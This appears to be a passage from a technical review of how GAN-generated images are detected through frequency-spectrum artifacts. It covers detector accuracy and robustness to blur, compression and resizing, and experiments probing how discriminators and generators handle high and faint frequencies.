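All three rows use the same kind of real photographs, so the drop from 98% to about 85% is good evidence that the linear detector was using traces of upsampling. Frank and colleagues say the scores are lower than those for the faces because the images are smaller and need fewer upsampling steps.

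They were surprised that the binomial filter lowered accuracy so little compared with the bilinear filter, because the average spectrum of the binomial images showed fewer visible artifacts. To find out what the detector was using, they trained another linear detector with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights for the binomial images formed a grid across the spectrum. Repeated copying during upsampling would produce such a grid, but a general lack of sharpness would not.

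Stronger filtering made the images harder for a linear classifier to separate from photographs, but a small convolutional network still reached 100% accuracy on all three sets. The bound on total variation distance therefore implies that all three generators' distributions were about as far from the real one as possible.

### Identifying the source with a small network

The same small network produced the result mentioned at the start, in which it identified whether an image was real or which of four GANs had generated it. Ning Yu and colleagues had designed this task and used a network with roughly 9 million parameters, about 50 times as many as the small one. Frank and colleagues tested both networks and several older methods on celebrity faces and bedrooms, with 150,000 images from each source. With five possible sources, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

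| Method | Bedrooms, pixels | Bedrooms, coefficients | Faces, pixels | Faces, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 39.96% | 81.56% | 29.22% | 71.58% |
| Eigenfaces (a linear method) | 47.07% | 94.31% | 57.58% | 88.39% |
| Small network | 98.95% | 99.64% | 97.80% | 99.07% |
| Network by Yu and colleagues | 98.33% | 99.61% | 99.70% | 99.91% |

The older methods did far better on frequencies than on pixels, but the small network did well even on pixels. A discriminator also receives pixels and is usually much larger, so neither its input nor its size easily explains why it did not penalize these differences.

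Training on frequency coefficients instead of pixels made learning faster and less dependent on large amounts of data. With a fifth of the training images, the small network's accuracy on bedroom images fell to 85.82% with pixels but only to 99.14% with coefficients. The larger network usually settled after about 4,000 training steps on pixels and about 300 on coefficients. A difference that takes thousands of steps to learn from fixed images could be harder for a discriminator to learn, because the generator keeps changing during training, although these experiments did not test that.

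### Two numbers from the end of the spectrum

Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, needed even less information. They reduced each image to two numbers that describe the top quarter of its reduced spectrum. For frequencies $r$ between 0.75 and 1, they fitted the curve

$$c(r) \approx b_1\left(\frac{r}{0.75}\right)^{b_2}$$

where $c(r)$ is the average strength at that frequency, $b_1$ gives the amount of fine detail and $b_2$ its rate of change. They averaged wave heights instead of powers. In photographs of faces, the curve at first fell roughly with the fourth power of frequency. For most of the generators it was much flatter, with an exponent below 1. The detector found the five training images with the most similar values of $b_1$ and $b_2$ and took a majority vote.

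This detector uses a different trace from the grid, because the reduced spectrum dilutes sharp peaks and, above $r = 0.75$, covers only roughly diagonal patterns. Dzanic and colleagues doubt that upsampling explains the flat curves and think the limited spectra of convolution filters are a more likely explanation.

Dzanic and colleagues tested the classifier on images from StyleGAN, its successor StyleGAN2, the progressively grown GAN by Karras and colleagues (ProGAN), and two autoencoder-based generators, ALAE and VQ-VAE-2. They used 100 training and 900 test images from most sources. Overall accuracy on uncompressed images of 1024 by 1024 pixels was 99.2%. When they tested each generator separately against photographs, accuracy ranged from 97.4% for ProGAN to 99.9% for StyleGAN. The VQ-VAE-2 result is much less certain because they had only 17 large images from it and duplicated them to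 match the other sets.

Accuracy fell to 94.4% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and to 83.9% at quality 85. The second figure is barely above the roughly 83.3% that a detector would score by labelling everything "generated", because five of the six image sources were generators. VQ-VAE-2's images remained easy to recognize, however. Accuracy was only 88.8% on uncompressed images of 256 by 256 pixels. The photographs in that test were of cats, while some generators had produced faces or other animals, so differences in subject may have affected this figure.

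The two numbers are also easy to fake. Dzanic and colleagues rescaled the high frequencies of a generated image by the ratio of a photograph's fitted curve to the image's own. The image looked the same, but the detector classified it as real.

### Training on one generator and testing on others

A detector could succeed in all these tests by learning the quirks of particular generators. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang and colleagues instead trained a detector on images from one generator design and tested it on images from others. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and gave it pixels instead of spectra. The training set contained 720,000 images, half photographs and half from 20 ProGAN models, each trained on one category of objects. During training, they blurred and JPEG-compressed some images at random.

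They mainly reported average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones. Perfect ranking scores 100, and random ranking of equal numbers scores 50. Accuracy also requires a cutoff. Wang and colleagues measured it with the cutoff learned on ProGAN and with the best possible cutoff for each test set. These are the results for the detector that saw each kind of processing with a probability of 10%:

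| Test images | Average precision | Accuracy, ProGAN cutoff | Accuracy, best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 99.6 | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| BigGAN | 84.5 | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| CycleGAN | 93.5 | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| GauGAN | 89.5 | 78.9% | 85.5% |
| CRN | 98.2 | 86.3% | 95.3% |
| IMLE | 98.4 | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| SAN | 70.5 | 50.5% | 68.0% |

The detector often ranked images from an unfamiliar generator correctly but put the cutoff in the wrong place. It did badly on SAN, which enlarges real photographs, but scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which appeared after the original experiments. *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021) repeated the main experiments and reported somewhat better results than the original.

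CRN and IMLE, which turn labelled layouts into street scenes, are trained without a discriminator. The detector's success on them suggests that image-generating networks share some flaws with or without adversarial training, and that ProGAN's discriminator failed to remove these flaws. But the "real" images in these two tests are frames from a video game. *Stay-Positive* (2025), which retested detectors on the same collection, found that some patterns a detector associated with generated images also occur in the game's frames.

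Wang and colleagues also trained a detector on reconstructions of 44,000 photographs. They fitted a separate copy of ProGAN's generator to reproduce each photograph pixel by pixel, without a discriminator. This detector scored 100 on StarGAN and 98.2 on CRN but only 62.0 on ProGAN and 49.0 on GauGAN. Some shared traces therefore seem to come from the generator's structure alone, but they do not account for everything the ProGAN-trained detector used.

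The average spectra of ProGAN and BigGAN images showed few of the dots and lines visible for most other generators, so sharp spectral peaks do not explain everything either. Performance on ProGAN images also stayed at 100 after blurring, so Wang and colleagues suggested that the artifacts occur across frequency bands and not only at the highest frequencies.

### Blur, noise and compression

Tests by Joel Frank and colleagues had already shown that the signal was fragile when Frank said in a Ruhr University Bochum press release, *Recognising fake images using frequency analysis* (2020), that he expected the artifacts always to reveal machine-made images. The group applied common kinds of processing to about half of the bedroom images in the five-class task. JPEG quality varied between 10 and 75, and cropping removed 5% to 20% along each side before they enlarged the image again. They then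 tested networks trained on clean images and networks trained on similarly processed ones.

| Processing | Pixels, clean training | Pixels, retrained | Coefficients, clean training | Coefficients, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 60.56% | 88.23% | 61.42% | 93.61% |
| Cropping | 74.49% | 97.82% | 83.52% | 98.83% |
| JPEG compression | 68.66% | 78.67% | 71.86% | 94.83% |
| Noise | 59.51% | 78.18% | 48.99% | 89.56% |
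| Combination | 65.98% | 83.54% | 67.76% | 92.17% |

These averages understate the damage, because half of the images in each of the first four rows were untouched. If the coefficient network was still right on 99.6% of the untouched images, its accuracy on the blurred ones was only about 23%, close to chance. By the same calculation, it was right on about 44% of the compressed images and almost none of the noisy ones.

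Retraining restored most of the accuracy. By the same calculation, the retrained network was at least 90% accurate on compressed images. Frank and colleagues processed real and generated images alike, so the recovery is more convincing than in the CycleGAN experiment, where the retrained detectors may have learned to recognize compression. However, retraining does not protect against deliberate evasion. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Farid fooled the classifier with small changes designed to fool it.

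Retraining also assumes that the developer knows what kind of processing to expect. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, tested detectors on processed images and on images from unfamiliar generators and collections, and concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for practical use. Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?*, reached a similar conclusion after training seven detectors on the same ProGAN images. Halving the width and height of the test images had what they call "catastrophic effects". This is expected if much of the evidence lies near the Nyquist frequency, because the smaller images cannot hold those frequencies.

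ResNet-50 normally shrinks its input in the first layer. Gragnaniello and colleagues then removed this early downsampling from the detector by Wang and colleagues, and average accuracy on uncompressed images rose by about 15 percentage points. On BigGAN, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 93.5%, and the share of its images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 45.2% to 92.0%. Shrinking the input early evidently made useful traces harder for the detector to pick up. Discriminators also shrink their input, although they differ from this network in other ways.

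### File format and image size

Differences in compression can inflate a detector's score, and they are common. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six collections and found that the photographs were mostly JPEG files and the generated images were PNG files, which store pixels without loss. In the collection by Wang and colleagues, all the files were PNGs, but most of the photographs had earlier gone through JPEG compression, which leaves marks that converting to PNG does not remove.

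Grommelt and colleagues tested the effect on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with images from seven diffusion models and one GAN, BigGAN. Compressing the generated test images, even at quality 95, led detectors to label many more of them real. Compression could have caused this by destroying the traces of generation, so Grommelt and colleagues ran the same test on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, labeled 80.45% of the original photographs real. It labeled 94.84% real after compression at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60, which shows that it had learned to treat compression as evidence that an image was real.

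Image size had a similar effect. GenImage's photographs vary in size, while each generator produces images of one fixed size. The BigGAN-trained detector recognized most photographs but was less accurate on very small ones, close to BigGAN's 128 by 128 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. On test images compressed at quality 95, average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. The BigGAN detector, which had labelled every generated image compressed at quality 95 "real", now performed nearly as well at quality 60 as without compression. In a further experiment that also matched image sizes, average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set was less than a quarter as large. The original detectors had learned to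 rely on differences in compression and size, but retraining showed that they could also learn genuine differences between photographs and generated images.

These findings cast some doubt on how Wang and colleagues' detector worked. The team took photographs from each generator's own training set and put them through the same resizing and cropping, which limits differences in subject and size. Random compression during training reduces the compression bias but does not remove it, because, as Grommelt and colleagues point out, a photograph that was already a JPEG is then compressed twice and a generated image only once. Some of the benefit of random compression may therefore have come from reducing that bias. Later studies have controlled for compression more directly. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) includes tests on uncompressed real and generated images, and *A Bias-Free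 Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses test images saved in raw format for both classes.

These problems are less likely to affect Frank and colleagues' result on faces. The photographs came from StyleGAN's own training set, as Grommelt and colleagues recommend, and had the same dimensions as the generated images. Earlier compression could still have left marks in the photographs. But StyleGAN's discriminator was trained on the same photographs, and a generator that matched their distribution would have reproduced those marks. A detector that relied on the marks would therefore still have found a difference that the discriminator should have penalized.

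Such marks would, however, weaken the case that upsampling explains the perfect score. The comparison of three filters supports that explanation for the linear detector, but the small network's 100% on bedrooms could come partly from other differences.

Two tests on other images show that detectors can recognize GAN images without relying on differences in compression. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 real and 1,000 StyleGAN faces from a website that stored all of them as JPEGs. Their detector classified 83.6% of these images correctly, and 74.9% after resizing. Gragnaniello and colleagues used uncompressed photographs from RAISE, a collection of raw camera images. A detector that treated uncompressed images as generated would have misclassified these photographs. The version of their detector without early downsampling separated them from large StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 faces with about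 97% accuracy, although it was trained only on smaller ProGAN images and photographs of other subjects.

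## What trained discriminators respond to: two probes with opposite results

Frank and colleagues' linear detector separated StyleGAN's faces from photographs without error, but that does not show how StyleGAN's own discriminator responded to the same frequencies. Two groups tested trained discriminators directly by altering the frequencies in images and recording how the discriminator's output changed. One found that the discriminator hardly responded to high frequencies, while the other found that it relied on them too heavily.

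### Altering the high frequencies of photographs

In *SSD-GAN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) used the Fourier transform to change the strength of a chosen band of high frequencies in 1,000 randomly selected real images, then averaged the output of StyleGAN's discriminator over the altered images. The average stayed roughly the same unless they altered a wide range of frequencies. They concluded that a generated image could contain unusual high-frequency patterns without scoring lower, so training did little to push the generator toward the right ones.

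A steady average doesn't show that individual scores were steady, because some could have risen while others fell. If the recorded values are probabilities, as the paper's definition of $D$ implies, they also shrink differences between confident raw scores. A fall in the raw score from 4 to 3 lowers $D$ only from 0.98 to 0.95, while a fall from 0 to −1 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.27.

The discriminator also never trained on altered photographs. Even the optimal discriminator's output is undefined for an image that would come from neither the training set nor the generator. A trained discriminator's output for such an image depends on how the network extrapolates.

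Chen and colleagues also ran a small training experiment in which the only "real" image was a checkerboard of 16 by 16 pixels. A standard GAN failed to reproduce it in 10,000 training steps, but the GAN learned it when they added a one-layer classifier of reduced spectra to the discriminator. The generator could therefore produce the checkerboard, even though it enlarged its grids by bilinear interpolation, which suppresses fast patterns. This suggests that the standard GAN failed because of its training signal.

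### How downsampling could hide high frequencies

Chen and colleagues blame the discriminator's downsampling layers. A discriminator reduces a large image to a single score by repeatedly halving its resolution, which also halves the Nyquist frequency each time. Frequencies above the new limit are either removed or aliased to lower frequencies.

They disappear if the network blurs before it samples, as StyleGAN's discriminator does at every downsampling layer. One simple blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. In a row of $N$ values, it multiplies the wave at frequency $k$ by $\cos^2(\pi k/N)$. This factor is close to 1 for slow waves, one half at the new Nyquist frequency and zero for a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

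Without the blur, fast waves reappear as slow ones, which is aliasing. Suppose a row $x$ of $N$ values has the transform $X(k)$, and the network keeps only every second value. This is the same as multiplying the row by $\tfrac12(1 + (-1)^n)$, which sets the odd positions to zero, and then dropping the zeros. The factor $(-1)^n$ shifts the spectrum by half its length, so the transform of the shorter row is

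$$Y(k) = \tfrac12\big(X(k) + X(k + N/2)\big)$$

Zero insertion in the generator duplicates a spectrum, and downsampling does the reverse by adding the spectrum's two halves together. For example, a row of eight values can hold a wave that repeats once, $(1, 0.71, 0, -0.71, -1, -0.71, 0, 0.71)$, or one that repeats three times, $(1, -0.71, 0, 0.71, -1, 0.71, 0, -0.71)$. Keeping every second value turns both into $(1, 0, -1, 0)$.

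In an image, each value in the smaller spectrum is the average of four values in the larger one. Ribeiro and Schön (2021) note in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* that the four values cannot be recovered from their average. But the high frequencies still affect the result. *FVAR* (2025), which concerns another kind of image generator, treats this folded high-frequency content as useful evidence about edges and textures.

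Chen and colleagues illustrated both cases with a photograph. They sharpened it to strengthen its high frequencies, then downsampled the original and the sharpened version. After a Gaussian blur and average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, the two spectra did not differ significantly. With average pooling alone, false patterns appeared on a shirt. They argue that every further downsampling layer widens the band of lost frequencies.

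### What filters can preserve

The photograph experiment downsampled the image itself, but a discriminator usually applies learned filters before downsampling. Suppose the brightness along a row alternates between 99 and 101. Average pooling over pairs turns it into a flat row of 100, the same as plain grey. If a filter first doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours, the result alternates between −4 and 4, and setting negative values to zero leaves 0, 4, 0, 4. Average pooling turns this into a constant 2, while a plain grey row gives 0. Further blurring doesn't change a constant, so later layers can still distinguish the two rows.

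Setting negative values to zero is essential in this example because it turns a fast alternation into a slow component that survives the blur. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that convolution introduces no new frequencies, whereas nonlinear steps like this one do. The size of the slow component is proportional to the strength of the original pattern, so a very faint checkerboard produces a very faint signal. This fits the low-magnitude explanation that Schwarz and colleagues favour.

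A strided convolution, which shifts its filter by two pixels at a time, can preserve the information even without a nonlinear step. Ribeiro and Schön treat it as an ordinary convolution followed by sampling, so the filter acts before any values are dropped. One filter could average two neighbouring pixels, and another could compute half their difference. The pair 99 and 101 then becomes 100 and 1, from which both pixels can be recovered.

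A two-by-two block of pixels needs four such filters, and most layers have many more. The first block of the discriminator in the checkerboard experiment turned 256 pixels into 8,192 numbers, arranged in 128 grids of 8 by 8. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) points out that the usual calculation of the Nyquist limit from the stride is accurate for pooling and for some layers that do not increase the number of grids.

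Ribeiro and Schön tested whether networks make use of this possibility. They trained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, to identify which of 400 frequencies a noisy 32-by-32-pixel pattern contained. A 20-layer network was right 99.2% of the time, even though aliasing affected more than half of the frequency components in its downsampled grids. The residual networks generally did better than fully connected networks, which do not downsample. With stronger noise, adding filters could improve accuracy, but adding layers did not help. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the many filters retain enough overlapping information to tell the frequencies apart.

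Downsampling therefore does not by itself prevent a network from detecting high frequencies. But the patterns in that experiment had about three times the power of the noise, while the highest frequencies in a large photograph are extremely faint. The network also learned from fixed, correct labels for the frequencies, whereas a discriminator can reduce its loss by using any other difference between real and generated images.

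Two other results from Chen and colleagues complicate their explanation. The spectral classifier they added only changes how much weight each image has in training. No gradient passes through it, so the ordinary discriminator still determines the direction of every correction to the generator. If the checkerboard experiment used the same procedure, a discriminator with average pooling guided the generator to the pattern that the discriminator had supposedly lost.

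Chen and colleagues also replaced the downsampling in SNGAN, another GAN, with a wavelet transform, which turns each two-by-two block of values into four new ones and discards nothing. FID became worse on all three image collections, rising on bedrooms from 25.87 to 148.05. They suspect that the retained noise made it harder to learn what the images show. FID is not very sensitive to the highest frequencies, so the result does not rule out their earlier explanation, but preserving the information was evidently not enough to improve training.

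### A discriminator that relies on high frequencies

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied the discriminator of an SNGAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They split each image's spectrum at a chosen radius $R$ into a low part, with all frequencies up to $R$, and a high part, with the rest.

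With $R = 10$, Li and colleagues show several examples in which the discriminator gave the same prediction for an image and for its high-frequency part alone. The low-frequency part looked similar to the original but received a different prediction. They conclude that the discriminator used high frequencies as a shortcut and relied too little on the image's content. They think this makes the generator worse at learning the low frequencies.

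These examples are limited evidence, because a high part on its own is far from anything the discriminator received in training. The averages over the whole dataset are more informative, because Li and colleagues also combined the low part of one image with the high part of another. Whatever the value of $R$, a photograph's low part scored higher with the high part of another photograph than with that of a generated image. Generated low parts also scored higher with real high parts than with generated ones. Both versions in each comparison were artificial mixtures, so the mixing alone cannot explain the gap. This discriminator distinguished real high frequencies from generated ones and scored the real ones higher.

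The low-frequency part of a photograph scored higher on its own than when combined with the high-frequency part of another photograph. For generated images, the low-frequency part alone scored highest, above even the intact image, although no ordinary photograph has an empty upper spectrum. The discriminator therefore did not simply reward high frequencies that resembled those of photographs. A generator that followed this signal could move toward blur instead of realistic detail.

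One of their training experiments provides stronger evidence than the probe. They removed the high frequencies from generated images when training the discriminator, but left the photographs unfiltered and updated the generator with unfiltered images. FID rose from 20.05 to 350 at $R = 12$, to 100 at $R = 16$ and to 68 at $R = 18$, and returned to about 20 only at $R = 20$. Even at $R = 18$, the filter removes only about 9% of the frequencies, all in the diagonal corners of the spectrum. A discriminator that ignored high frequencies would have been largely unaffected. This one had probably learned to treat an empty upper spectrum as a sign of a generated image, which gave the generator a misleading signal.

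### Reconciling the results

The two probes differed in almost every respect:

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | StyleGAN | SNGAN |
| Images in training | Faces, 1024 by 1024 pixels | Varied small photographs, 32 by 32 pixels |
| Downsampling | Blur before sampling | Average pooling |
| Limit on steep responses | R1 penalty | Limits on each layer's weights |
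| Change to the image | Strength of waves in chosen bands | Removal or exchange of all waves above or below $R$ |
| Main result | Little response unless the band was wide | Strong response to high frequencies |

The width of the altered band accounts for part of the disagreement. At $R = 10$, the high part contains about 69% of the frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image, and Chen and colleagues also observed a response when they altered a wide band. But Li and colleagues still measured differences at $R = 16$ and above, where the high part contains at most about 21% of the frequencies, so bandwidth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

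Image size probably matters too, because the highest frequencies are weaker in larger images. In a typical photograph, the highest-frequency wave along a row of 32 pixels is 1/16 as high as the lowest-frequency one, compared with 1/512 for a row of 1024 pixels. Li and colleagues were therefore altering much stronger patterns than those near StyleGAN's Nyquist frequency. A discriminator that responds weakly to faint patterns could produce both results.

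The contrast may also depend on the stage of training. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN3 with the discriminator of StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's direct successor. For one version, they began by blurring every image the discriminator received, and reduced the blur to zero over the first 200,000 images. Without the blur, training tended to collapse early, because the generator was sometimes slow to produce high frequencies and the discriminator could identify its images too easily. A discriminator for large images can therefore depend heavily on high frequencies while the generator's errors are large. Chen and colleagues tested a finished discriminator, after training had removed the generator's most obvious errors.

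The effect of blurring inside the discriminator remains untested. Average pooling lets more aliasing through than a stronger blur, and *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) argues that networks may learn to depend on aliasing artifacts. This could make SNGAN's discriminator more sensitive to high frequencies than StyleGAN's. But the two networks also differ in their losses and in how they limit steep responses, and neither group reports trying its probe on the other's discriminator. A clean comparison would require training discriminators that differ only in their downsampling, then testing them with image changes of equal size in pixel values.

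The probes also differ in that one alters only the strength of waves, which leaves edges in place, while the other exchanges the high-frequency part, which moves them. A discriminator could respond to misplaced edges while tolerating the small errors in strength that the detectors use. Exchanging only the strengths between real and generated images would test this.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

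Both probes recorded the discriminator's output, but the generator learns from the gradient of that output with respect to the image's pixels. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* points out that this gradient can contain a checkerboard, because backpropagation through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, the same operation that causes uneven overlap in generators.

With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, some pixels receive up to four times as many contributions to their gradient as others. Their position on the grid alone can give them much more influence on the score than their neighbours.

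Odena and colleagues tested the effect in a GAN whose generator had no built-in tendency for or against checkerboards. When the discriminator's first layer was a convolution with a stride of two, the generated images had strong patterns that repeated every two pixels. When it was an ordinary convolution, the patterns were very mild. The discriminator can therefore cause artifacts as well as fail to penalize them. Odena and colleagues found related evidence in DeepDream, which alters an image by following the gradient of a trained network. Its images had severe artifacts when the network stayed in a fixed position, but fewer when the position changed at every step.

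Other forms of downsampling produce different patterns in the gradient. The backward step through average pooling gives every pixel in a block an equal share, which is equivalent to nearest-neighbour interpolation. The backward step through the blur with weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter is equivalent to linear interpolation. Neither creates the two-pixel alternation on its own, but both leave weakened copies of lower-frequency patterns at higher frequencies, as they do in a generator. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, sends the whole gradient to that value's position. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the less regular high-frequency patterns they also saw in DeepDream images.

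## The generator and the discriminator tested apart

The probes of StyleGAN and SNGAN used discriminators from complete GANs, in which the generator and discriminator had affected each other's training. Schwarz and colleagues instead tested the two networks separately. In one experiment they gave a generator the correct pixels as its target, and in another they used a discriminator to correct an image's pixels without a generator.

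### A generator with the correct pixels as its target

Schwarz and colleagues paired each of ten 64-by-64-pixel images with a fixed set of random numbers and trained a smaller version of ProGAN's generator to turn each set into its image. The loss was the average squared difference between the output and the target. They compared four upsampling methods: bilinear interpolation, nearest-neighbour interpolation, zero insertion and reshaping. In reshaping, the network computes four small grids and interleaves them, so that each two-by-two block of the larger grid takes one value from each small grid.

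High frequencies in photographs are also weak, so a network that fails to reproduce them might have trouble with either their frequency or their low strength. To separate these possibilities, Schwarz and colleagues made artificial images with two equally strong spectral peaks, near 0.1 and 0.8 of the diagonal Nyquist frequency. They repeated the test on small versions of CelebA's face photographs.

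On the artificial images, the generator with bilinear interpolation learned the low peak early but had trouble fitting the high one throughout training. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, it eventually fitted the high peak. With zero insertion or reshaping, it learned both peaks at about the same speed but produced far too much power at the highest frequency, which indicates a checkerboard pattern.

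The difference between the two kinds of interpolation comes partly from how much each one weakens high frequencies. For a diagonal wave at 0.8 of the Nyquist frequency, the final nearest-neighbour step preserves about 10% as much of the amplitude as it does for a low-frequency wave. Bilinear interpolation preserves about 1%, so the layers after it have to create or amplify nearly all of the high-frequency peak.

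Schwarz and colleagues measured the match between output and target by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher value is better, and each increase of 10 decibels divides the mean squared error by ten. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 25 levels and 40 decibels to about 2.5.

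| Upsampling in the generator | Artificial images | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 30.7 | 40.9 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Reshaping | 38.6 | 42.3 |

On the artificial images, the squared error with bilinear interpolation was about 56 times that with zero insertion. The gap was much smaller on faces, where high frequencies contribute little to the error.

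### Why squared error neglects faint frequencies

The generators with zero insertion had the correct value of every pixel and still produced checkerboards. Schwarz and colleagues explain this with Parseval's theorem, which says that a signal's total power is the same whether we add it up over pixels or over frequencies. Let $e(x,y)$ be the difference between output and target at each pixel. With the scaling of the Fourier transform used earlier,

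$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} e(x,y)^2 = \sum_{k,l} |\hat e(k,l)|^2$$

The left side is the mean squared error, so the loss is a sum over frequencies. If the output gets a wave wrong by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its height, that wave adds $\varepsilon^2 S(k,l)$ to the loss, where $S$ is the target's power at that frequency. The same relative error therefore adds less to the loss at a frequency with less power. In a typical photograph 64 pixels wide, the fastest wave along a row has about 1/1,024 of the power of the slowest. Leaving out the fastest wave completely adds about as much to the loss as getting the slowest wave wrong by 3%.

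A low cost doesn't by itself make learning slow. If gradient descent could adjust every pixel freely, the error at each frequency would shrink at a rate proportional to itself:

$$\frac{d\hat e(k,l)}{dt} = -c\,\hat e(k,l)$$

The constant $c$ is the same for all frequencies, so weak waves would approach their targets as quickly as strong ones in relative terms. But a generator uses the same weights for many frequencies, so a change that slightly improves a strong wave can lower the loss even if it makes a weak one much worse.

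To test this explanation, Schwarz and colleagues added a loss on the logarithm of the reduced spectrum:

$$L_S = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\big(\log \tilde S_{\text{out}}(r) - \log \tilde S_{\text{target}}(r)\big)^2$$

where $R$ is the number of frequency radii. With this loss, twice the correct power costs $(\log 2)^2 \approx 0.48$ at any radius, however faint the target is there. The extra loss removed the peak at the highest frequency for both zero insertion and reshaping, while PSNR changed by at most 2.1 decibels. Bilinear interpolation benefited less, which suggests that a shortage of high frequencies is harder for later layers to correct than an excess.

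The filters after zero insertion can therefore cancel the checkerboard it creates if the loss penalizes that pattern enough. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that upsampling alone does not explain the spectral artifacts of GANs and that the discriminator's training signal may be at fault. Their result also suggests that AutoGAN's reconstructions carried traces, even though its generator had the correct pixels as a target, because a faint checkerboard hardly changes the pixel loss. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) reports a related problem in generators that produce an image in a few steps, and improves fine detail by computing the loss separately at several scales.

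The test shows only that suitable weights exist for ten images and that training can find them when an added loss supplies the correct spectrum of each image, but a GAN's generator receives only the gradient of a real-or-generated score. The reduced spectrum is also averaged over directions, so a generator could match it and still make errors that cancel in the average.

### Pixels trained directly against a discriminator

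To test the discriminator alone, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the generator with ten grids of adjustable pixel values, one for each of ten images. The discriminator received a label identifying the target image. Training alternated as in an ordinary GAN. The discriminator learned to distinguish each real image from the matching grid, and the discriminator's gradient then changed the grid's pixels directly. Because the grids could represent any image, any remaining error had to come from the discriminator or the training procedure.

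The discriminator was a slimmed-down version of ProGAN's, trained with the R1 penalty. Schwarz and colleagues tried three kinds of downsampling and, for comparison, a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel and nothing is downsampled. These are the PSNR values of the resulting images:

| Downsampling in the discriminator | Artificial images | Faces |
|---|---|---|
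| Average pooling | 16.3 | 25.4 |
| Blur, then average pooling | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Strided convolution | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| None (fully connected) | 26.2 | 28.1 |

The grids acquired the low and high peaks of the artificial images at about the same pace, whichever downsampling the discriminator used. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' argument that downsampling hides high frequencies from a discriminator, at least as a general claim. The remaining errors were at frequencies where the target had little power, including those between the two peaks. In images of faces, the high frequencies have little power, so the discriminator's trouble with weak frequencies looks like trouble with high ones.

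Schwarz and colleagues also removed the low frequencies from an image so that the high ones dominated, the reverse of the usual order. The discriminator then guided the pixels to the right high frequencies but did badly on the low ones. The researchers conclude that the discriminator's performance at a given spatial frequency depends on how strong that frequency is in the image, not on how high or low it is.

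The images were also much worse overall than those from the generator test. On faces, the three convolutional discriminators left typical errors of about 13 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Schwarz and colleagues checked that the discriminator's raw scores approached zero during training, meaning it rated real and generated images about equally likely to be real. So even with only ten images to learn, the discriminator barely distinguished the originals from copies with considerable errors.

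Schwarz and colleagues attribute visible flaws in these images to downsampling because the fully connected network's images were reasonably good, but downsampling accounts for only part of the gap. The fully connected network scored about 3 to 4 decibels higher on faces than the convolutional ones, and the generators trained on correct pixels scored about 7 to 14 decibels higher still. A single score for a whole image gives less guidance than a separate error for every pixel.

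Changing the discriminator's input had a large effect. Schwarz and colleagues added a second discriminator that received only the reduced spectrum. This greatly improved the images' spectra but often not the images themselves, because very different images can have the same reduced spectrum. For example, with blurred pooling, PSNR on the artificial images fell from 23.3 to 15.6. When the second discriminator was instead a fully connected network that received the full Fourier transform, PSNR on faces was between 46 and 54. With a convolutional network given the same input, it was at most 27.5. The fully connected network is not a practical remedy because it needs too many weights for large images.

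### Why faint frequencies might be hard to penalize

Experiments show that discriminators are weak at frequencies with low magnitude, but the cause is unknown. Parseval's theorem does not explain this weakness, because a discriminator does not add up squared pixel differences.

A simplified case shows that the R1 penalty is not a sufficient explanation. Suppose the discriminator is linear, with score $s = v \cdot x + b$, and has to separate a single real image $x_{\text{real}}$ from an adjustable one $x_{\text{gen}}$. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is $v$, so R1 penalizes $|v|^2$. As long as the scores are close to zero, the best weights are

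$$v = c\,(x_{\text{real}} - x_{\text{gen}})$$

for some constant $c$. The generated pixels then move straight toward the real ones, just as they would under squared error, and every frequency converges at the same relative rate. The effect that Schwarz and colleagues observed must depend on something this example leaves out, such as the discriminator's depth, its shared filters or the limited time it has to adapt.

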